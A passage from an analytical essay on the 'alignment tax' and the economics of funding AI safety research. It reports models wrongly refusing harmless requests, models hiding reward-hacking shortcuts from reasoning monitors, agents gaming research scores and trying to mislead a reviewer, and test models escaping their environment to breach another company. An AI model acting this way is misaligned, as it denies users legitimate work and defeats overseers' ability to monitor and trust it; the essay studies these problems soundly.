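|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

These refusals came from the models rather than from classifiers, so they do not extend the series above. Haiku's zero is not a sign of success, because the model refused only one sequence, a harmless one. Opus refused toxins about as often as Sonnet, within the margin of error, but made roughly a sixth as many wrongful refusals. Sonnet's alignment tax would be heavy for a biologist, even if most other users never noticed it.

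These measurements can't be combined into a single figure for the alignment tax because accuracy, computing power and wrongful refusals are measured in different units. Leike's proposal would convert lost accuracy into computing power, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues calculated how much extra computing power would restore what their models had lost. A tax is also hard to interpret without knowing the level of safety achieved in return, as SafeChain and Haiku both show.

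### From video games to commercial chatbots

Human feedback is the best case for early research, because work on it began years before the products that use it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to give AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula. In experiments with Atari games and simulated robots, a person watched two short clips of the system's behaviour and chose the better one, and the system learned from many such choices what the person wanted.

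Systems could already learn from human preferences, but this took too much human effort to use with the most advanced systems of the time. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) presented a method meant to reduce that effort. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it complex new behaviours.

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains the next steps. The 2017 method had adapted older preference-based techniques to deep learning, showing people the clips on which its predictions disagreed most. In 2018 some of the same researchers let people demonstrate a task first, so that learning did not start from nothing. OpenAI then moved the method from games to text, applying it to summarising in 2019 and 2020 and to customers' requests with InstructGPT in 2022.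 ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used nearly the same method.

The approach was first tested on Atari games, and eight years later it was still used to train commercial models, although the systems themselves had changed almost completely. According to Huang and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used a final stage of reinforcement learning to make its 2025 reasoning model R1 more helpful and less harmful.

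The early work also trained people. Christiano and Leike co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper. Two of their 2017 co-authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later worked on Anthropic's 2021 measurements. Ord had recommended this kind of investment in skills, though author lists cannot show how much it sped up the later work.

### Whether the same work sped up capabilities

The main objection to human feedback is that its success sped up AI development. A method that makes a small model more useful than one 100 times larger gives companies a reason to build and sell more AI. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. On this view, ChatGPT turned a laboratory technology into a mass product, attracted billions of dollars and left less time to solve harder safety problems.

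Christiano replied to this objection in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that having people judge a model's actions is the simplest plausible approach to alignment, and that researchers need a working version of it before they can study how it fails. He thought human feedback had had little commercial effect, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more as models improved, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway. He also argued that holding it back would hide what models could do, making progress more sudden once somebody tried it. He did not claim that every improvement to the method helps with alignment.

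Askell and colleagues' experiments only partly support the claim about imitation. Learning from preferences clearly beat imitation on tasks where answers could be ranked from better to worse, such as summarization, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. The two methods differed little when answers were simply right or wrong. Most of what people ask a chatbot to do is closer to the first kind of task. Christiano also wrote only two months after ChatGPT appeared, before much of the investment that followed.

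A more basic difficulty with the defence is that both effects of the 2017 research depend on how long others would have taken to develop learning from human feedback without it, which is uncertain. If others would soon have developed it anyway, the research did little to speed up capabilities, but it also did little to lower the alignment tax. This is more plausible because the main step in 2017 was to adapt older preference-based techniques. If nobody else would have done so for years, the research deserves more credit for safer chatbots and more blame for faster progress.

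Early research might bring forward a safety method by three years and a commercial boom by one, so the two effects need not cancel out. But researchers cannot infer either number from the history of a single technology, just as they cannot infer from the history of solar panels what the panels would have cost without early support.

### Early work that found less use

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, instead used mathematics to study idealised reasoners in its research on agent foundations during the 2010s. One problem was how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent. Another was corrigibility, or how to design a system that does not resist correction by its operators.

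Ouyang and colleagues cited MIRI's paper on corrigibility as an example of how abstract alignment research had been, and contrasted it with their own work on products that people were using. Researchers and AI companies still use the concept of corrigibility. But the theory did not give developers a training method, and none of the savings measured above came from it.

MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that MIRI had not solved alignment and at least knew that it had not. In early 2024 the organisation announced that it considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time, and it made policy and public communication its priorities.

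That verdict applies a stricter standard than the one Ouyang and colleagues used. MIRI was asking whether its work would make a system safe even if it were far more capable than people, and by that standard human feedback has not succeeded either. But the two programmes differed greatly in how much they lowered the alignment tax for present developers. Someone funding alignment in 2015 could not easily have known which would lower it more, so the return on early research has to include both, just as the return on early energy subsidies has to include the technologies that stayed expensive.

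### How long safety knowledge lasts

Early research lowers later costs only if its results still hold when developers need them. Cook and Corlouer assumed that 3 per cent of the stock of safety research becomes outdated each year, so half would still be useful after 23 years, but some recent findings have lost value much faster.

Later training can weaken the effects of safety training. The 32-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues studied gave harmful answers to 16.7 per cent of harmful requests before it was trained in reasoning and 60.4 per cent afterwards. Two other models built from the same base showed smaller increases. However, researchers still knew how to restore the safe behaviour, and doing so took little data. Xie and colleagues needed only ten examples to make a model refuse effectively, so they think the training mostly activates something the model has already learned.

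Monitoring is a harder case. Reasoning models write down much of their reasoning, and *CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, showed that a second model could read this text and catch cheating. This worked far better than checking actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor was the weaker model. It also required few extra resources, because the models already wrote the reasoning out. But the paper warned that punishing a model for what it writes there could teach it to hide its intentions instead of changing them.

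Google later reported an accidental example. Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. Google's longer safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details.

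According to the main figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, yet signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a similar run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

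As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 89 of them appeared in its reasoning. If the total rose by 26 per cent, it took 126 at the end, of which 80 appeared in its reasoning. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have counted about 10 per cent fewer shortcuts, although the true number had risen by a quarter. The penalty would have seemed to improve safety with almost no alignment tax.

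Even without such a penalty, a different penalty that is routine in human-feedback training can have a similar effect. It keeps the model close to its starting point, and Ouyang and colleagues used a mild version to train InstructGPT. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a penalty of this type led models to take shortcuts while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. A technique that was harmless in a model without written reasoning may need to be checked again in one that has it.

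In December 2026, AISI reported a broader decline in monitorability. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested advanced models before their release and found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI summarises the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

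One of those properties is that a model has to write down its working to solve a hard problem. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. Google and OpenAI both reported that their newest models were harder to monitor than earlier ones.

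The decline is uneven. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning. Cheng points out that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more control over its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist, so part of the apparent trend may come from better measurement. But AISI saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself, and its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

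OpenAI's 2025 tool depends on models that reason openly, and it may become less useful as models have less need to do so. OpenAI's warning against punishing written reasoning has held up, and Google cites its own accident as a reason to avoid the practice. Research into how training goes wrong may stay useful longer than a technique that relies on a convenient feature of present models. This is only one example, and nobody has yet measured a yearly rate of loss to replace Cook and Corlouer's 3 per cent.

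### The tax on far more capable systems

Nearly all of these measurements concern behaviour that people can check. A contractor can tell whether an answer follows an instruction, and a researcher can count how often a model refuses a harmful request. Human feedback depends on people being able to make such judgements. If a system produces a plan that no person can evaluate, people may reward the system because the plan seems good, and more feedback of the same kind will not help.

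Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only in systems more capable than people. They defended it as a quick way to get evidence about what works and as a component of several proposals for aligning such systems. Askell and colleagues were also concerned that extremely capable AI might be a different kind of problem. They thought the best preparation was to align current models first, and warned that more intensive methods than theirs might have a higher alignment tax.

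Their curve, on which the tax disappeared as models grew, should therefore not be extended to much stronger systems. It shows only that 14 sample conversations confused large models less than small ones. A fall in the tax on GPT-3 or a 7-billion-parameter model is compatible with the later peak that Cotton-Barratt expects.

For such systems, the size of the tax may not be a meaningful question yet, because a developer can compare an aligned model with an unaligned one only if some method produces an aligned model. Taylor and colleagues write that "Alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Until a method works, the size of the tax is unknown, and it could still be the maximum tax described on LessWrong, at which no aligned system is useful.

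The decline in monitoring may be an early sign of what a higher alignment tax would look like. Reading a model's reasoning has added little to the tax because written reasoning was a by-product of making models more capable. If developers find training methods that make models more capable but leave less of their reasoning in writing, they will have to give up some capability to keep the reasoning readable or pay for another form of oversight. The benchmark scores, computing costs and refusal rates above do not include this possible increase in the tax.

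## Evidence on automated safety research and the case for waiting

AI agents have begun to do alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) puts the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, not counting its experiments, compared with the $150 an hour paid to human researchers. If agents keep improving, a funder might do best to save its money now and buy much more research with it later. In climate models, exogenous progress favours postponing emissions cuts for the same reason. Unlike Ord's point about nearsightedness, this objection applies even to work on the right problem.

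### How much faster later research has to be

Suppose 100 people could work on safety for the next four years, followed by a six-month critical period when agents can do the research. The early work would total 400 person-years. In six months, the same 100 people would do only 50 person-years of work without agents, so agents would have to make research eight times as fast to match the early work. If the critical period lasted two years, research would only have to be twice as fast.

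If research in the critical period were 80 times as fast, agents could repeat the four years of early work in about 18 days. Doing the work early would still save those 18 days, which would matter a lot if the danger were growing quickly at the time and very little otherwise.

Making research eight times as fast takes more than eight times the labour, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If output is the square root of the product of labour and computing power, agents would have to supply 64 times as much labour with the same computing power, or 16 times as much with four times the computing power. Gan's condition for waiting also requires productivity to grow rapidly from the start of the takeoff period.

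### Speed-ups inside AI companies

Most available measurements of how much AI speeds up research concern capabilities. The most detailed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal test results and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

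The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

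*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

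Google reported in October 2026 that AI had automated some parts of its AI research but had not significantly accelerated the process as a whole, and that people remained involved. In an interview the following month, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if AI does much of the work but people still limit how fast the research goes, though the interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment.

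Doubling the pace of overall progress probably requires a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities improve through better methods and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding better methods, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

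Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, used a different measure, the amount of code Anthropic's contributors added per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the new code was as good as the old, but others at METR disagree.

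The eightfold speed-up in the earlier example should be compared with the rate at which methods improve, which Cotra estimates is two to three times the old rate. At that pace, six months of work with agents cannot yet replace four years of work at the old rate. Agents may become fast enough, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

A funder outside the companies could easily miss the right moment to switch from saving to spending. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the scores of models that Anthropic had not released are included.

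### Agents that do alignment research

Unlike these figures, two experiments by researchers at Anthropic directly measure safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents an open problem in alignment. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the experiment imitated this with a small language model as the teacher and one eight times larger as the student. The student had to learn from the teacher's imperfect judgements which of two chatbot answers was better.

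The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

score = (student − teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80 per cent of the time, a method that gets the student to 75 per cent closes three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so part of their gain may come from fitting the test.

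The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect that a better implementation would have raised it more, but they found that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

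The August experiment covered ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety rules. For each failure, Chen and colleagues set five agents to work for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. For all ten failures, the best-scoring methods improved the models on tests the agents had never seen. The methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

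Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150. Starting agents from a human idea did not improve their results, but in April agents had done much better when each began with a different research direction.

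The winning methods also had an alignment tax. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten cases probably is not. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed a model's abilities, but their check was too coarse to catch losses of this size.

In the test closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further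 training on other tasks.

Anthropic has a stake in these results because it wants to automate alignment research so that safety can keep pace as AI begins to build itself. The results are still good evidence that agents can already do alignment research cheaply when the task is to fix a known problem and progress can be scored reliably.

### What the agents took from earlier research

Such scores exist only because people built the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues gave the agents three to five published benchmarks for each failure and kept another hidden. Methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests. If nobody had developed ways to measure deception by 2026, an agent at $4 an hour would have had no deception score to improve.

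The agents also relied on published methods. In the work on flattery, 98 per cent of the methods they proposed followed an approach that J. Wei and co-authors published in 2023. The agents normally began with a literature review. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4 per cent. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

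Cheap automated research, like progress in car batteries, is only partly exogenous, although the case for waiting treats it as exogenous. Companies will build more capable agents for commercial reasons, whatever safety funders do. But how much alignment research those agents can do also depends on the benchmarks and published work they can build on.

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, because the tests become too easy. Chen and colleagues also had to choose a suitable model for each failure. A benchmark may therefore be very useful if it is built a year or two before agents can use it, but of little help if it is built ten years before.

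### Checking the results

An agent trying to get a high score may find ways to do so without solving the problem. In April, agents found correct answers by changing one submitted answer at a time and watching the score. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they did not need the teacher's judgements. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and agents kept finding new ones after each fix.

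Chen and colleagues used another AI system to look for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score, but eight had tried to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. The low rate is somewhat reassuring, although the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

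Much of alignment research, such as finding out what a model knows but does not reveal, has no score to measure success. Bowkis and co-authors, cited by Chen and colleagues, argue that automating research on such problems can be dangerous because people may not notice errors. A developer might then build a more powerful system based on a mistaken result.

Safe automation also depends on which abilities AI acquires first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk. A developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has developed or deployed, and its safety range is the most capable AI it could develop or deploy safely. Safety research extends the range, while capability research advances the frontier. The developer also needs to know where both are (risk evaluation) and be able to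 stop before the frontier passes the range (capability restraint).

If AI learns to do difficult alignment research while it is still within the safety range, developers can use it to extend the range, and each extension makes a better automated researcher safe to use. If it learns to do so only beyond the range, developers would have to rely on research from a system they have no good reason to trust. Earlier human research can determine which happens.

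Risk evaluation is not yet precise enough to make this easy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Checking can also limit how much agents speed up research. Suppose that people spend a fifth of a project's time checking results, and agents do everything else ten times as fast. The project then takes 28 per cent of its original time, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the agents were instantaneous, it would be at most five times as fast, compared with eight times in the earlier example. If researchers had first cut the checking time by three quarters, the same tenfold agents would make the project 7.7 times as fast. Early work on checking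 is therefore worth more if agents later do most of the research, because it speeds up everything they produce.

In April, Wen and colleagues still spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with those ideas themselves. But they expected later ideas to be harder to verify, and wrote that the main bottleneck was already moving from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. In September 2026, Codreanu and co-authors reached a similar conclusion about science in general, that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

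### Time that agents cannot save

More agents do not help with what Ord called serial depth, where each experiment depends on the last. In the August experiment, a training run took half an hour, so one agent could in principle run 96 in a row in its 48 hours. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each test took three days, 96 in a row would take more than nine months.

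Political responses to AI risk are also slow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's examples are passing laws, keeping dangerous systems away from people who would misuse them, and reaching an agreement between the United States and China. AI may help people deliberate, but better software cannot make a legislature debate ten times as fast.

Faster capability progress leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a race that makes AI development twice as fast. A model that would have been the best available for six months is then the best for only three, so safety researchers have half as long to study it and use it as an assistant before a more dangerous successor replaces it. They therefore make less progress at each level and know less when AI reaches the levels that matter most.

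People who favour racing reply that alignment research depends on advanced AI, as something to study and as a source of labour, so slower development would slow alignment research too. Slower development does delay better tools, but it also gives researchers more time with each set of tools before the danger rises. The relevant measure is how much safety research has been done by the time AI reaches a given capability.

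The argument is weaker if AI itself is causing the acceleration, as METR believes it mostly is at Anthropic, because the same agents could then speed up safety research. If capabilities and safety research both move twice as fast, safety researchers have half as much time with each generation but get just as much done. They fall behind only if safety research speeds up less. Chen and colleagues consider this a real possibility, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get than feedback on safety. Competition can widen the gap by giving companies a reason to assign most of their people and agents to capabilities.

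### Which early work keeps its value

Searching by hand for better ways to train a known failure out of a soon-to-be-obsolete model has already lost much of its value, because agents do this well enough that a funder has little reason to pay people for it. The funder can pay for agents now, so this is not a reason to postpone the work. Results from small models are the most likely to lose their value, because a method that works on them may fail on a commercial system, as in the April experiment.

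Work on evaluation is more valuable if it is done before safety research is automated. This work includes benchmarks for failures that are still rare or minor, audits that agents cannot easily game, and ways of judging research that has no numerical score. Work on laws, international agreements, and studies that take years should also start early. More people should be trained early to tell sound results from merely plausible ones, because agents will produce far more results than today's researchers can read.

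It is harder to decide whether theoretical research of the kind MIRI did should be done now or left for AI agents. If nobody can score this research, agents will not take it over soon, but funders also cannot easily tell whether human researchers are making progress. The most useful early theory may be work that turns vague problems into testable ones.

A funder who saves money for later will also need someone to do the research then. Companies use more capable models internally than they sell, so the best automated researchers may be available only to the companies that built them. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher and promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured. It disbanded the team the next year. According to press reports cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, it never kept the promise.

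## What gives AI developers a reason to make safety cheaper

In climate models, a carbon price gives firms a reason to look for cleaner technology and to use it once they find it. Popp found that without a carbon price, even the best research subsidies achieved very little. No government puts a comparable price on the risks AI systems create, so developers' reasons to make safety cheaper have come mainly from their customers and fear of accidents.

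### What customers pay for

AE Studio expects customers to provide much of the incentive. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* cites Georgetown, a conservative city in Texas that switched to renewable electricity in 2015 because wind and solar offered lower and more stable costs. On this view, companies will similarly choose aligned AI once reliable systems earn more money. Each safety method that also improves performance makes safety look less like a burden, so more companies invest in it.

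Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, uses the term "alignment windfall" for an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI and also to raise its own profits within 3 to 12 months. Its main example is factored cognition, or splitting a task into small steps that people can check separately. Elicit's users are researchers who stake their reputations on the answers, so a design that is easy to supervise also makes the product more valuable.

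Elicit, like AE Studio, had a business interest in the argument, because it was hiring and presented its own product as the best existing example of a windfall.

The success of human feedback is good evidence that customers reward ordinary reliability. AE Studio lists ten more recent methods that improved both safety and performance. One is a small add-on model that corrects a larger model's answers, making them more helpful, more honest and less harmful. Four of the ten were tested on mathematics, common-sense or planning problems. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* counts these four as alignment techniques, but answering more mathematics problems correctly is a gain in capability and does not show that companies will pay for safety their customers cannot see.

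Customers notice when a chatbot invents a fact, but they are unlikely to notice that a model would fail once in a million uses or that it behaves well only during tests. Much of the damage from such failures would also fall on other people. Elicit's examples of alignment taxes mostly concern failures like these. They include preparing a system for situations unlike its training and stopping it from acquiring power, which might make it less profitable in the short term.

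Solar power is an imperfect comparison because a buyer of AI cannot easily tell an aligned system from one that only appears aligned. Electricity from a solar panel is the same product as electricity from coal, so buyers need only compare price and reliability of supply. The difficulty of verifying alignment also makes public support harder to design. Many governments supported solar power through feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for each kilowatt-hour, and an electricity meter shows how much they owe.

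AE Studio cites feed-in tariffs as a model and suggests giving AI companies computing credits, grants and preference in government contracts. Nobody can measure alignment the way a meter measures electricity, so governments would have to reward companies for using approved methods or testing new ones. A commenter on AE Studio's post asked whether officials could tell real safety work from capability research that companies had relabelled to get the subsidy. AE Studio also accepts that methods like the ten it lists are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems.

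### Safety work that companies would do anyway

Companies may develop profitable safety methods without outside help, but Elicit argues that they can only choose among the methods they know about. Start-ups plan a few months ahead and keep their discoveries secret, so outside researchers can help by finding profitable safety methods and publishing them.

A 2026 argument gives less reason for hope about such outside work. Safety protects AI companies' reputations and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation, so they fund it until another dollar of safety research earns no more than another dollar of capability research. If a charity pays for safety work that a company would otherwise have bought, the company can spend less on safety and more on capabilities, and the total amount of safety work hardly changes. The charity's money displaces safety research the company would have funded, whereas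 Popp's crowding out affected research in other fields.

Outside safety work adds least when it simply replaces a company's own. Suppose the first unit of safety is worth $10 million to a company, each further unit is worth $1 million less, and every unit costs $4.5 million. The company buys six units. If a charity supplies two of them, the company buys only four, and the total is still six. If instead outside researchers find a way to produce each unit for $2.5 million, the company buys eight. Research that lowers the alignment tax can therefore increase safety even when the company seeks only profit.

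That benefit lasts only until the company would have found the cheaper method itself. If that would have taken a few months, a funder gains little by paying for the research. A company also won't pay for a safety measure that has no commercial value, however cheap it becomes. This is a reason to fund research on much more capable systems, methods of verifying international agreements, and political advocacy, which companies have little commercial reason to pay for.

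A second part of the argument is that visible failures make companies and governments more worried, so they put more effort into safety, which leads to fewer failures and less worry. Work that prevents minor failures might therefore delay stronger rules. Taken to its conclusion, this would mean holding back some safeguards while AI systems are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. That would be dangerous, because nobody knows exactly when systems will become strong enough to cause one, and minor failures do real harm.

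Recent events support the claim that accidents change what companies spend. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for their hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and began monitoring its riskiest work more closely (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI says it will not pass this on to customers.

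Besides the breach, another cause was OpenAI's finding in August that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

OpenAI now has a direct financial reason to make its monitoring cheaper, as Anthropic had with its classifiers, whose computing cost fell steeply. OpenAI's monitoring serves a different purpose, so its cost may not fall as far. But OpenAI pays for the monitoring every day, and that recurring expense is probably the closest thing in AI to a carbon price.

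### How much companies spend on safety

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the company estimated that from 13 to 20 July safety work used about 6 per cent of its research compute and AI-driven research used about 12 per cent.

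The 6 per cent is less than the roughly 9 per cent of research compute that safety gets in Gan's full-speed scenario. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety. That share is far higher, although budgets include salaries as well as compute.

A single week may not be typical, since one large training run can shift the shares substantially. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training advanced models, so safety's share of compute does not directly measure effort (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026)). A safety team could employ a tenth of the company's researchers and still use only 3 per cent of its chips. The case for measuring compute is that outsiders can check it; Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical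 metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026)).

OpenAI's experience shows why checking promises matters. In 2023, it promised 20 per cent of its compute over four years to Superalignment, a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that studied how to control superintelligent AI. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. They all said that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left, in May 2024.

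Tech Brew later summarised a *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's actual share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or very little until the fourth year. Because the promise referred to the compute OpenAI had in 2023, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company's compute grew. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would be 2.5 per cent of the total in the fourth year, and 5 per cent would be about 0.6 per cent.

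In a published letter, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). According to NDTV, OpenAI replied that it would give 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as covering safety efforts across the whole company. That promise is much easier to keep, because a company could count its work on preventing harmful answers, which customers already reward, and give nothing extra to research on superintelligence.

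Staff numbers are harder to track. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left OpenAI by late August 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned in May. Such departures reduce one company's effort but not necessarily the field's, since the researchers can continue their work elsewhere.

### Liability and uncertain harm

A government that wants to strengthen these incentives has to act before it knows which kinds of AI will prove harmful. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) models this problem with two competing versions of a new technology. Either version may be harmful, and people find out only by using it.

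To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose version A has a benefit of 10 but has turned out to do harm of 15, so nobody should use it. One more improvement would raise its benefit to 20 and leave the harm unchanged, for a net gain of 5. Version B, which does not exist yet, would start with a benefit of 10 and might also do harm of 15. If the chance of harm is 20 per cent, B is worth 7 on average, so most scientists should work on B. If the chance is 40 per cent, B is worth only 4, so most should keep improving A, even though everyone knows that A is harmful.

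Gans calls this doubling down, and it is a reason for caution about banning research on a technology because of its early problems. But the model is a poor guide to dangerous AI. In its main version, harm stays the same as the technology improves, whereas AI systems may become more dangerous as they become more capable. The model also assumes that people still control a harmful technology in the second period and can stop using it. Finally, scientists in the model can make a technology more useful but not safer, so the model cannot show how much safety research a policy would bring about.

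Gans finds that liability for harm after it happens works better than restrictions in advance in many of the cases studied. Liability also has an advantage over a tax on known harm, because a company that may have to pay damages later must consider possible harm too.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI system will cause $10 billion of damage. A company that is fully liable faces an expected cost of $1 billion, so it would pay up to $500 million for a safety measure that halves the chance. It also gains from any research that makes the measure cheaper. But if the company could pay only $2 billion before going bankrupt, the measure would be worth just $100 million to it. If a catastrophe ended civilisation, no court could enforce liability at all. Liability therefore gives companies the strongest incentive to prevent harms that are limited and easy to trace to one company, and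 customers already dislike many of these harms.

### Required spending and required measures

Governments could instead require companies to spend a minimum amount on safety. This would increase safety research, but it would give companies little reason to make safety cheaper. A company that found a way to halve the cost of a safety test would still have to spend the same total. Companies would also have a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety research.

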